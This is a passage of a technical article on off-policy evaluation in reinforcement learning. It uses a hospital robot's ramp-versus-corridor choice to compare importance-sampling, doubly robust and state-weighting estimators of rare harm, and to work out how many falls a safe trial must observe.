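The gap between 4,000 and 16 million arises because the two measures count errors differently. An episode with ten ramp crossings in a row has a weight of 10 billion, but would turn up only about once in ten trillion runs. Leaving out such episodes lowers the average weight by only 0.001, so the hospital could ignore them and still get a good estimate. But squaring their weight makes them dominate the variance, and they contribute about 60% of the mean squared weight. When the mean squared weight is infinite, the mean squared error can be infinite too. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the average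 absolute error may still be moderate in such cases.

The hospital shouldn't plan on 4,000 episodes, though. The spread of $\ln w$ is about 4.7, or a factor of about 100 in either direction, so for a route this short the formula gives little more than the order of magnitude. With 4,000 episodes, there is still a 78% chance of recording none with five or more ramp crossings. With 400,000, the average weight would usually fall between 0.6 and 1.

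*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) narrows that range. It studies the estimated probability of an event as the problem gets harder, for example because the event becomes rarer. It proves that the ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 exactly when a certain weight becomes negligible compared with $n$. That weight is the importance weight of an episode drawn from the target policy, given that the event happens, divided by the event's probability.

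If the "event" is simply that the robot makes a run, the condition concerns the ordinary weights of the target policy's episodes. The middle one has five ramp crossings and a weight of 4,039, which matches the Kullback-Leibler figure. But about one in six has seven or more crossings and a weight of at least 1.5 million. So 4,000 episodes is where the data begin to represent the target policy's ordinary runs, and the hospital needs millions if it also wants its more ramp-heavy ones. (The theorem is about a limit, so for ten junctions this is only a guide.)

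### How close the policies have to be

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) use $C$ for the largest importance ratio that any single decision can have. For episodes of $T$ decisions, their guarantee for importance sampling needs a number of episodes proportional to $C^T$, which they call the curse of horizon. This exponential growth disappears if $C$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/T$, which requires the two policies to be more alike when episodes are longer. They acknowledge that this restricts the method to target policies very close to the one that collected the data.

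In the hospital, moving the policies closer together means sending the robot up the ramp more often. In the next table, the target policy is the same and each crossing still has a 1% chance of a fall.

| Chance that the data-collection policy takes the ramp | Falls per 1,000 episodes | $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$, ten junctions | Mean squared weight, ten junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 4,039 | 16 million |
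| 0.1 | 10 | 165 | 27,000 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 9 | 87 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (the target policy) | 49 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the data-collection policy's ramp probability from 5% to 10% doubles the rate of falls but cuts the mean squared weight by a factor of about 600. The hospital would then need far fewer episodes, so the riskier policy could cause fewer falls in total. Alternatively, the hospital could keep the 5% policy and evaluate a target policy closer to it. The mean squared weight over ten junctions stays below 3 for any target policy that takes the ramp between 5% and 12% of the time.

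A well-designed data-collection policy that differs from the target policy can give an estimate with lower variance than running the target policy itself. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) builds on earlier findings of this effect. The ideal sampling distribution makes each outcome likely in proportion to its probability under the target policy times the size of $X$. If $X$ is never negative, sampling from this distribution gives zero variance. But if $X$ is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the distribution consists entirely of falls, so a safe trial can't use it to measure harm.

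### What no unbiased estimator can beat

All of this concerns importance sampling, and a different estimator might do better with the same data. Jiang and Xie give an example with two actions and a single state, to which the agent always returns. The data-collection policy picks between the actions at random, and the target policy always picks the same one. Over ten decisions, only one recorded episode in 1,024 matches the target policy throughout, and importance sampling gives all the others a weight of zero. Yet the data contain thousands of examples of each action in that state, so an analyst could simply add up the average rewards. The exponential loss of precision here comes from the estimator, because importance sampling treats every sequence of actions as a separate branch of a tree, even when the branches pass through the same state.

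*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang and Li, separates this kind of difficulty from the kind that no estimator can remove. It uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Its main bound applies when the analyst assumes nothing about which histories are equivalent, so that the state is the entire history so far. There are finitely many possible observations and actions, and all the reward arrives at the end. Write $w_{1:t}$ for the product of the first $t$ ratios (1 when $t$ is 0) and $v(s)$ for the expected final reward from state $s$ under the target policy. From $n$ episodes, the variance is at least

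$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_b\left[w_{1:t}^2\,\operatorname{Var}\big(v(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big)\right].$$

The bound again includes the squared cumulative weight, multiplied by how much the environment's next random event changes the robot's expected return. It therefore grows exponentially with the horizon when the policies keep differing by a constant factor at each decision and chance still affects the outcome late in the episode. A doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights with a model of the rewards, reaches the bound if its model is perfect.

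If different histories can lead to the same state, a lower bound applies. The cumulative weight gives way to the ratio

$$\frac{P_\pi(s_t, a_t)}{P_b(s_t, a_t)},$$

which compares how often each policy reaches state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$ there, by any route. For example, suppose the only random event is a delivery score with variance $\sigma^2$, which the robot receives after the tenth junction. If the score could depend on the whole path, the bound is 16 million $\times\, \sigma^2/n$. If the tenth junction is the same place however the robot got there, only the last choice matters and the bound is $5.26\,\sigma^2/n$. The horizon has dropped out completely. In general it stays harmless as long as the data-collection policy visits the target policy's states and actions often enough, and estimators that work with states instead of whole histories try to exploit this.

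Treating two histories as the same state is a judgement about the world. For example, brakes may be hotter after six ramp crossings than after none, in which case "the tenth junction" is not a single state. Jiang and Li put the history-based bound first because every assumption made in evaluation makes the result less credible. That seems right to me when we are testing whether a policy is dangerous. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that when the number of states is large, no method can avoid the exponential growth without further assumptions.

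A lower bound from September 2026 shows how hard off-policy evaluation can become when the log omits information. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) describes an agent in a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step the agent can continue in its lane or go through one of two gates, each of which puts it in a particular lane. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The analyst knows everything except which lane the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The target policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

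The data-collection policy takes every action at least a sixth of the time, and the data include many visits to both lanes. But going through any gate erases all trace of the first step, so only episodes without a gate provide information about the target policy. At each step after the first, a data-collection policy that has not yet used a gate continues without using one with probability 2/3, so these episodes become exponentially rarer as the horizon grows. To be right 90% of the time, the best possible estimator needs 43 episodes with a horizon of 4, 1,110 with a horizon of 12, and 143,982 with a horizon of 24.

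Jajoo verified the main proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics, and simulations matched the predicted error rates. The corridor is a deliberately bad case, and Jajoo does not present it as a typical navigation task. The example also requires a data-collection policy whose choices depend on its past actions, since after using a gate it tends to use the same one again. Two of the paper's comparisons are still useful for planning a safe trial. Seven episodes of the target policy itself would answer the question at any horizon, if running it were acceptable. If the log recorded which lane the agent was in after its first step, four episodes from the original data-collection policy would be enough.

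## Which estimators lower the variance, and what do they cost?

Estimators that improve on plain importance weights accept some bias, add an assumption or use a model. When they estimate harm, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. An estimate that is too high may lead the hospital to reject a useful policy, while one that is too low may lead it to deploy a dangerous robot over the lobby.

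### Dividing by the total weight

The plain estimator divides the weighted total by the number of episodes. The *self-normalised* estimator, also known as weighted importance sampling, divides it by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the recorded weights happen to be too small, the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink, and much of the error cancels. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded returns, so it stays within their range. The per-decision version divides each reward's weight by the average weight at that decision. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang and Li, describes this version as the most practical estimator in the importance-sampling family.

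Self-normalising the weights can improve the estimate a lot. In the ten-junction example, the true value was 15 points. The plain estimate from 1,000 episodes, none with more than three ramp crossings, was 2.2 points, and the self-normalised estimate from the same data was 12.6.

Weighted importance sampling is biased towards the value of the data-collection policy. With a single episode the weight cancels, since $wG/w = G$, so the expected estimate is the value of the policy that collected the data. At the single junction, where the target policy's chance of a fall is 0.005, the expected estimate is 0.0005 from one episode, about 0.0029 from ten and about 0.0048 from 100. The bias vanishes as the number of episodes grows, but in small samples it makes the target policy look closer to the safe one than it is.

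The bias lasts longer on longer routes. In the 1,000 episodes above, the self-normalised average is 2.6 ramp crossings per episode, while the target policy makes five. Even an analyst who knew the exact risk of each crossing would estimate the harm at about half its true level. Dividing by the sum of the weights also hides a warning sign, the average weight of 0.17, so the analyst should report that average separately.

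When coverage is missing, self-normalising also loses the valid lower bound that plain weights give. With data from the always-corridor baseline, plain weights put the target policy's value at no less than 0.5 points, while self-normalised weights estimate it at 1 point, the baseline's own value. If the ramp earned nothing, the self-normalised estimate would be twice the true value of 0.5.

### Capping the weights

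Another remedy is to *clip* the weights, replacing any weight above a cap $c$ with $c$ itself. No episode can then dominate the average. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_b[\min(w,c)\,X] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_b[\max(w-c,\,0)\,X].$$

If $X$ is never negative, the last term can only lower the estimate. The analyst assumes that episodes with large weights contribute little to the total.

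At the single junction, a cap of 5 halves the ramp's weight. The estimated value drops from 1.49 points to 0.995, just below the baseline's 1 point, so the hospital might reject a more productive policy. Underestimating reward is a cautious error, so clipped weights are useful for lower confidence bounds on reward. But the same cap also halves the estimated chance of a fall, from 0.005 to 0.0025. Underestimating harm can make a dangerous policy look safe, and collecting more data with the same cap doesn't correct the error.

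Mean squared error, the usual score for comparing estimators, can make this bias look like an improvement. With 200 episodes, the plain estimate of the chance of a fall has a root-mean-square error of about 0.016, and clipping reduces this to about 0.008. Always answering zero, whatever the data, gives an even lower error of 0.005. For a safety decision, it is therefore better to check the bias first. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) reports bias and variance alongside mean squared error for five ways of limiting large weights, over 10,000 runs of 1,000 samples each.

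Clipping has a similar effect inside a learning algorithm. Goodall and colleagues cap the ratios in a rule for learning a policy's value, and note that the learned value then settles between the values of the two policies. With a cap of 5 at the junction, the rule would settle on a fall rate of about 0.0033.

The analyst can get a cautious estimate of harm by assuming that all the weight that clipping removed belonged to falls. The clipped weights average 0.75, so a quarter of the target policy's probability is missing, and the upper limit on the chance of a fall is $0.0025 + 0.25 = 0.2525$. This limit is far too high to be useful here. Another approach is to raise the cap as the data grow. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) raise it in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size.

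### Starting from a model and correcting it

The *doubly robust* estimator begins with a model's prediction and uses the weighted data to correct it. Write $\hat x(s,a)$ for the model's prediction of the outcome $X$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat x(s_i,a) + w_i\big(X_i - \hat x(s_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

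Suppose the model predicts a 0.2% risk of a fall on the ramp when the true risk is 1%, and correctly predicts zero risk in the corridor. The target policy takes the ramp half the time, so the model alone would give it a fall rate of $0.5 \times 0.002 = 0.001$. The recorded episodes use the ramp 5% of the time, with a weight of 10, and the fall rate there exceeds the prediction by 0.008 on average. The expected correction is therefore $0.05 \times 10 \times 0.008 = 0.004$, which brings the total to the true 0.005. If the model instead overestimated the ramp risk at 5%, it would give a fall rate of 0.025, and the expected correction would be $-0.02$, which again brings the total to 0.005.

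The cancellation works for any model, because the weighted predictions have the same average as the first term:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w\,\hat x(s,a)] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat x(s,a).$$

It requires correct action probabilities, coverage, and a model that doesn't depend on the episodes used for the correction. Jiang and Li suggest fitting the model on one part of the data and using the other part for the correction.

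The name "doubly robust" comes from settings where the analyst also has to estimate the data-collection probabilities. Only the probabilities or the model then has to be right. If a logging error halves the ramp's weight to 5, the estimate with the optimistic model above is 0.003, because both are wrong and the weights correct only part of the model's optimism. With a model that has the correct 1%, the estimate is still 0.005, because the wrong weight multiplies an average error of zero.

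A good model reduces the variance because the weights now multiply its prediction errors instead of the whole outcome. The ramp earns 1.98 points on average. If the model predicts this, a safe crossing that earns 2 points leaves only 0.02 for the weight of 10 to multiply. Over an episode, the estimator makes the same correction at every decision, working backwards from the end:

$$D_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\hat q(s_t,a) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}\big(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\big), \qquad D_{T+1} = 0.$$

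Here $\hat q(s,a)$ is the model's estimate of the total reward from that action onwards, and $D_1$ is the estimate for the episode. If the model predicts zero everywhere, the estimator reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

How much does this help with falls? The next table uses the single junction, with a perfect model for the doubly robust row. To get the variance of an estimate, divide the figures by the number of episodes. (The self-normalised row assumes a large sample.)

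| Estimator | Expected value estimate (true: 1.49) | Variance | Expected fall estimate (true: 0.005) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 1.49 | 17.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 |
| Self-normalised | 1.49 | 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.0496 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Doubly robust | 1.49 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0495 |

The perfect model cuts the variance of the value estimate by a factor of about 90, but the variance of the fall estimate by only 1%. Clipping reduces the variance of the fall estimate more, but it also shrinks the estimate, so the relative error is unchanged. Even a perfect model can't predict which crossing will end in a fall. It predicts 0.01 for each crossing, so when a fall happens, the weight still multiplies an error of 0.99. Jiang and Li prove more generally that the doubly robust estimator reduces only the variance due to the random choice of actions. They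 describe a variant that also removes some of the variance due to the environment's randomness, but it introduces a bias that depends on errors in the modelled transitions. Using this variant to estimate falls would mean trusting the model's own predictions of falls.

The doubly robust estimate is unbiased when the probabilities are right, but a typical estimate can still be too low. About 90% of data sets with 200 episodes contain no fall. Suppose one of them has ten ramp crossings and the model correctly predicts a fall rate of 0.005. The ten safe crossings produce a correction of $-0.005$, which cancels the model's accurate prediction and makes the estimate zero. With eleven crossings, the estimate is negative.

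### Using the model alone

Dropping the correction leaves a purely model-based estimate. van der Laan and Kallus present plain weighting and pure modelling as limiting cases of the doubly robust formula, which reduces to plain weighting when the model is set to zero and to pure modelling when the weights are set to zero. Some models simulate the environment, while others predict the total reward directly. *Fitted Q evaluation* takes the second approach. It fits a model to predict each action's reward plus the model's current estimate of the total reward the target policy would collect afterwards, and repeats this until the predictions settle.

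Model-based estimates tend to vary little between data sets, but they can be biased in either direction. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) points out that a model trained on another policy's data may concentrate on areas irrelevant to the target policy. If a model is trained only on data from corridors, nothing in that data constrains its predictions about the ramp. If it extrapolates from familiar actions to unfamiliar ones, it will predict no falls. According to Jiang and Li, this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

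Some researchers report several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses a simulated model, fitted Q evaluation, self-normalised weights and a doubly robust estimator with self-normalised weights, because their biases and variances differ. Disagreement among them is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because the doubly robust estimator reuses the fitted Q predictions and none of the four can detect a harm that is missing from the data. The study also estimates the data-collection policy and mixes it with 5% uniformly random choice. At the hospital's junction, this smoothing would raise the ramp's apparent probability from 0.05 to 0.0725, and the self-normalised fall estimate would converge to about 0.004 instead of 0.005.

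### Weighting states instead of histories

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid multiplying ratios along the route by comparing how often each policy visits a state. Let $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ be the shares of time that the two policies spend in state $s$. The target policy's average reward per step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_b}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)}\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\,r(s,a)\right].$$

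Their example is an agent on a circle of states. The data-collection policy usually steps clockwise, and the target policy steps anticlockwise as often as the data-collection policy steps clockwise. Both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so the first ratio is 1 and only the ratio for the current action remains, however long the run.

The method also works for episodes if the analyst compares state visits at each time step. Suppose the ten-junction route has a 1% risk on every ramp crossing, and the junction number captures everything relevant about the state. The target policy's chance of a fall is about 0.049. With 20,000 episodes, history weights give this estimate a standard error of about 3, which is far too large for estimating a probability. The correct state weights, if known, would reduce it to about 0.005. State weights can therefore make estimates of rare harm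 more precise if the data contain enough falls (about 100 in this case).

In practice, the analyst has no record of how often the target policy visits each state and has to infer it. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, in the long run, the weighted flow into a state equals that state's weight. They search for weights that keep this balance under many test functions, each of which measures imbalance in a different pattern of states. With unlimited data, if the test functions include the target policy's true value function, the error in the estimated reward is at most the largest imbalance across them. Nobody knows that value function beforehand, so the analyst needs a rich set of test functions.

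Later methods change how the analyst finds the weights. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, traces their development from the work of Liu and colleagues to DualDICE, which does not need the data-collection policy's probabilities, and GenDICE, which handles long-run averages. According to the survey, the ratio of visits must still be finite, and the long-run approximation is credible only if the starting point's influence fades fast enough.

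van der Laan and Kallus start with equal weights, work out what weights the next states would need if the current ones were right, and repeat. They prove that this converges as long as the chosen family of functions can represent the true weights. Combining the fitted weights with a fitted value model gives a doubly robust estimate whose error is bounded by a multiple of the product of the two errors, so a moderate error in each can produce a small error in the result.

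The most serious risk is an incomplete state. Suppose the ramp is harmless when the brakes are cold, but each crossing adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a fall on every later crossing in the same run. The target policy would have about 0.0225 falls per episode. The data-collection policy seldom takes two ramps in one run, so nearly all its crossings are on cold brakes. Weights based on the junction number alone would give an estimate of about 0.00225, a tenth of the true figure, and more episodes would not correct it. When repeated dangerous actions increase the risk but the state omits this build-up, the target policy looks safe because the safe policy's data contain few such repetitions.

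Missing coverage produces an error in the same direction. van der Laan and Kallus handle it by stopping the calculation at the first state and action that the data don't cover. The result is again a lower bound, which is cautious for reward but too low for harm. They also give an upper bound, which assumes the worst possible outcome after the stop. At the single junction, if the baseline always takes the corridor, the bounds on the target policy's chance of a fall are 0 and 0.5, and the data can't narrow that wide range.

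### Which estimator has done best in tests?

Voloshin, Le and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite. They tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to video games, and varied the horizon, the randomness and the mismatch between policies. They repeated each experiment ten times and used 10,000 episodes of the target policy to calculate its true value.

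No estimator won consistently. The most successful was MAGIC, a method by Thomas and Brunskill that combines doubly robust corrections for part of an episode with a model for the rest. Using fitted Q evaluation as its model, it came within 10% of the best score in 30.0% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone managed 23.7%, and the state-based estimator of Liu and colleagues 19.0%. Among methods that used only action weights, the self-normalised per-decision form tended to do best. The results depended on the conditions:

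| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Long horizon, large mismatch, small set of states | State-based weights highly competitive |
| Little data | Fitted Q evaluation best among the model-based and state-based methods |
| Random environment, little data | Models often beat their doubly robust versions |
| Incomplete state, large mismatch, plenty of data | Doubly robust family well ahead of models |
| Video game with 1,000 steps and images as states | No model-based or state-based method clearly beat the average of the recorded returns |

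Two of the findings matter for a safe trial. Lengthening the horizon made estimates about ten times less accurate, but a comparable increase in the difference between the policies at each decision made them about 100 times less accurate. When Voloshin and colleagues hid part of the state, doubly robust estimators did better because their action weights did not depend on the model being right. This supports keeping some correction based on known action probabilities when hidden conditions such as hot brakes could matter.

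Errors still vary widely among state-based methods. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) compared several methods over 100 repetitions in two simulated environments and four robot-arm tasks. In the first environment, where the agent observed the full state, GenDICE had about 15 times the squared error of DualDICE. In the second, which hid part of the state, DualDICE had about 50 times the error of GenDICE. The paper's own method, a value model that looks one or two steps ahead, had the lowest average error in every environment except the first, where its error was 0.047 and that of BestDICE, another state-based method, was 0.004.

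Fitted Q evaluation also beat the new method there at predicting the value of individual states (0.018 against 0.144), but did worse on opening a tap (1.96 against 0.14 or less). Biswas and colleagues did not vary the horizon or include plain importance sampling in their main comparison, so their results don't show when action weights would have been better.

These tests are also easier than the hospital's problem because their data included plenty of the target policy's behaviour. In the robot-arm tasks, the data-collection policy was a mixture of the target policy and a broader exploration policy. In the taxi simulation of Liu and colleagues, where state weights did almost as well as running the target policy, it was a mixture of the target and a version from slightly earlier in training. A safe data-collection policy is designed to differ from the target, and it differs most where the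 risk is greatest. The benchmarks also score estimates of average reward by squared error, which would favour an estimate of "no falls" in a small trial.

An analyst can't simply pick the best estimator by testing candidates on held-out data, because the data don't contain the target policy's true value. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain that even the squared error of one-step predictions can favour the wrong value model, since it also penalises a model for randomness in the next state. They instead compare candidates in pairs and use the difference between the two to look for errors in each. This method often chose more accurately than an earlier tournament method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They also show that a version of the earlier method that rescales each comparison by its spread in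 the data can fail when the candidates differ mainly in rare states that the held-out sample missed, which for the hospital could be the states in which the robot falls.

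## How much harm must the data contain?

Importance sampling can only reweight falls that happened, so if the data contain two falls, the estimated fall rate rests on two events, even if there were also thousands of safe crossings. A safer data-collection policy has fewer falls per episode and therefore has to run for longer. Whether it causes less total harm than testing the target policy directly depends on each policy's falls per episode multiplied by the number of episodes it needs.

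### Counting catastrophes

The following calculation comes from no published paper. It needs only plain importance weights and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the squared average of a product is at most the product of the two average squares. Assume that the hospital records $n$ independent episodes, knows the action probabilities, and has coverage of every way the target policy could fall. Let $X$ be 1 if an episode ends in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, with probability $p$ under the target policy and $q$ under the data-collection policy. Since $X = X^2$, we can write $wX$ as $wX \cdot X$, and so

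$$p^2 = \left(\mathbb{E}_b[wX \cdot X]\right)^2 \le \mathbb{E}_b[w^2X^2]\;\mathbb{E}_b[X^2] = \mathbb{E}_b[w^2X^2]\;q.$$

The variance of the estimate $\hat p$ is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_b[w^2X^2] - p^2\right) \ge \frac{p^2(1-q)}{nq}.$$

Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{\text{standard error of } \hat p}{p} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{nq}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}.$$

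The limit depends on the two policies only through $nq$, the expected number of catastrophes in the data. If the target policy collects the data, $q$ equals $p$ and the limit becomes the exact error of simply counting catastrophes. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, gives the same formula for that case. In his example, an event has a probability of one in a million, and a relative error of 10% takes 100 million samples, in which the event would happen about 100 times.

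For a relative error of 20%, $nq$ has to be about 25. At the single junction, where the data-collection policy takes the ramp one time in twenty and the target policy takes it half the time, this gives:

| | Running the target policy | Running the data-collection policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall per episode | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Episodes for a 20% relative error | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected falls | 25 | 25 |
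| Time at fifty runs a day | 100 days | 2.7 years |

Plain importance sampling spreads the harm over more episodes and does not reduce it.

This is also the best case, and the junction reaches it because every fall there has the same weight, 10. On the ten-junction route, the weight of a fall can be anything from 0.03 to 10 billion. With trajectory weights, the hospital would need about 1.8 billion episodes, containing some nine million falls, to learn as much as it would from 25 falls under the target policy. Correct state weights would reduce the number of falls needed to about 25, but not much lower, because the derivation uses only the fact that $wX$ averages to $p$, which is also true of state weights.

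A better estimator would not help at the junction either. The only unknown there is the fall rate on the ramp, and by the Cramér-Rao bound, the relative error of any unbiased estimator is at least $\sqrt{0.99/(nq)}$. An analyst who assumes something about the fall rate can get a smaller error, but then part of the answer comes from the assumption.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a more lenient measure than the standard error. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies it to rare events, again with $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the critical sample size. For an estimate of $p$, the episodes that matter are the target policy's falls. At the junction, the data-collection policy produces a fall once in 2,000 episodes, so $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$ is 2,000, and the hospital expects one fall in that many episodes. On longer routes, the critical sample size contains at least one expected fall. So even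 by this more lenient measure, the estimate does not start to work until the hospital has collected enough data to expect at least one fall.

### What the slower test is good for

The limit applies to estimates of harm but not of reward, because every episode provides some information about reward. Estimating the target policy's value at the junction to within 1% by testing it directly would take about 1,200 episodes and cause about six falls. With a doubly robust estimator and a very good model, about 900 episodes from the data-collection policy would be enough, and they would cause half a fall on average.

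A slow test can still help limit harm. Under the data-collection policy, the hospital would see a fall about every forty days instead of every four, which leaves time to investigate each one and stop the trial. The same 25 falls can also be used to evaluate several policies. If the hospital is comparing ten target policies that differ only in how often they take the ramp, testing each one directly would cause about 250 falls, while collecting one shared data set would cause 25. The ten estimates would then share their errors, so if one were too low, all of them would be. And if the policy already in use sometimes takes the ramp, its old logs may contain falls that can be reused without causing new harm.

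### A certificate from data without a catastrophe

The hospital may only need to be confident that $p$ is below some limit $p_{\max}$, not to know $p$ precisely, and a long run without a fall could show that. For a direct test, the rule of three says that after $n$ independent episodes without a fall, one can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$.

A similar rule holds for data from another policy, again by a calculation of its own that assumes independent episodes, known action probabilities and coverage. Let $W$ be the largest weight that a catastrophic episode can have. Then

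$$p = \mathbb{E}_b[wX] \le W\,\mathbb{E}_b[X] = Wq,$$

so a target policy that exceeds the limit forces $q$ above $p_{\max}/W$. The chance of seeing no catastrophe would then be less than

$$\left(1 - \frac{p_{\max}}{W}\right)^n \approx e^{-n\,p_{\max}/W},$$

which drops to 5% when

$$n \approx \frac{3W}{p_{\max}}.$$

The hospital's limit was one fall in 10,000 episodes. A direct test would need 30,000 episodes without a fall, which would take less than two years. With $W = 10$, the data-collection policy would need 300,000 such episodes, which would take more than sixteen years.

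How much harm should the hospital expect along the way? Since $q$ is at least $p/W$, the expected number of catastrophes in the longer run is

$$nq \;\ge\; \frac{3W}{p_{\max}} \cdot \frac{p}{W} = \frac{3p}{p_{\max}}.$$

A direct test has exactly this expected number of catastrophes, $3p/p_{\max}$. The two tests cause the same expected harm when every catastrophe has the weight $W$, as at the junction. Otherwise, the test with the safer policy causes more harm in total. If the target policy is exactly at the limit, we would expect three falls in either test. If it is ten times safer than required, we would expect 0.3 falls, and it would pass about 74% of the time. The hospital can stop at the first fall, which limits the harm to one fall, but the chance of that fall is the same in both tests. On the ten-junction route, $W$ is 10 billion, and the certificate would take 300 trillion episodes.

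Direct tests of this kind are already impractical for some technologies. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the engineering press, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three. If the cars were exactly that deadly, about three people would die over that distance. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence. Collecting the miles with a more cautious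 driving policy and reweighting them would require even longer distances.

### Actions the safe policy never takes

Everything so far assumes coverage. Suppose instead that the hospital has data only from the baseline that always takes the corridor. The ramp might be perfectly safe, or every crossing might end in a fall. The baseline would produce the same records in both cases, so any method of analysis would give the same answer. The target policy's chance of a fall is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so that answer must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

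*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) takes a similar approach to single decisions in general. It gives a lower bound on the squared error that any estimator, even the best possible one, must have in the worst environment.

Plain weighting counts missing outcomes as zero, so it can make a bad policy look good. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes a case with rewards between −1 and 0 in which a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's actions are missing from the data and each earns −1, its weighted estimate is also −0.1, even with unlimited data. In the paper's image-classification experiments, plain weighting learned much worse policies when rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The only change was that zero became the best possible outcome instead of the worst.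 Zero is also always the best possible outcome for counts of falls.

When the data do not identify a policy's value, an analyst may still be able to bound it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target policy's value into a part the data identify and a part they do not. If the outcome has known limits, the worst-case bounds come from assuming the lowest and then the highest possible outcome for the unidentified part. For the always-corridor baseline, this gives the same range as before, 0 to 0.5.

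Narrower bounds need a further assumption. Khan and colleagues mainly consider smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar average outcomes. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average outcome of an action in situation $x$, and suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then every situation $x'$ in which the data do cover the action limits what can happen in $x$:

$$\mu(x') - L\,d(x,x') \;\le\; \mu(x) \;\le\; \mu(x') + L\,d(x,x'),$$

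where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two. The analyst takes the tightest of these limits. For example, suppose a baseline sometimes tries the ramp when the floor's moisture reading is 0.5 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, and never when the floor is wetter. If the fall rate is 1% at a reading of 0.5 and $L$ is 0.02, the fall rate at 0.8 lies between 0.4% and 1.6%.

They tried this on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, which had shown its featured articles at random. They kept only the visits that matched a more selective policy and used them to evaluate policies that would also show less promising articles to some users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked coverage. A fitted model alone overestimated the click rate. With $L = 1$, the bounds corrected for this and were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

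The difficulty is choosing $L$. The data can show that a value is too small but not that it is large enough, because, as Khan and colleagues point out, the outcome may be much less smooth where there are no data. They recommend finding the largest $L$ at which the policy would still be acceptable, then judging whether the outcome is plausibly that smooth. For rare harm, the required smoothness will often be implausible. Even if the ramp were perfectly safe at a reading of 0.5, a limit of one fall in 10,000 at 0.8 would require the fall rate to rise by no more than 0.0001 between the two readings, but wet floors tend to become slippery rather suddenly.

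The bounds also need a lot of data. In a test on a classification data set, even the worst-case bounds contained the true value (with a margin of 0.01) only 75% of the time at 1,000 samples, but 99% of the time at 10,000. The bounds account for what the data cannot identify but not for sampling error, so a safety decision would need an extra margin.

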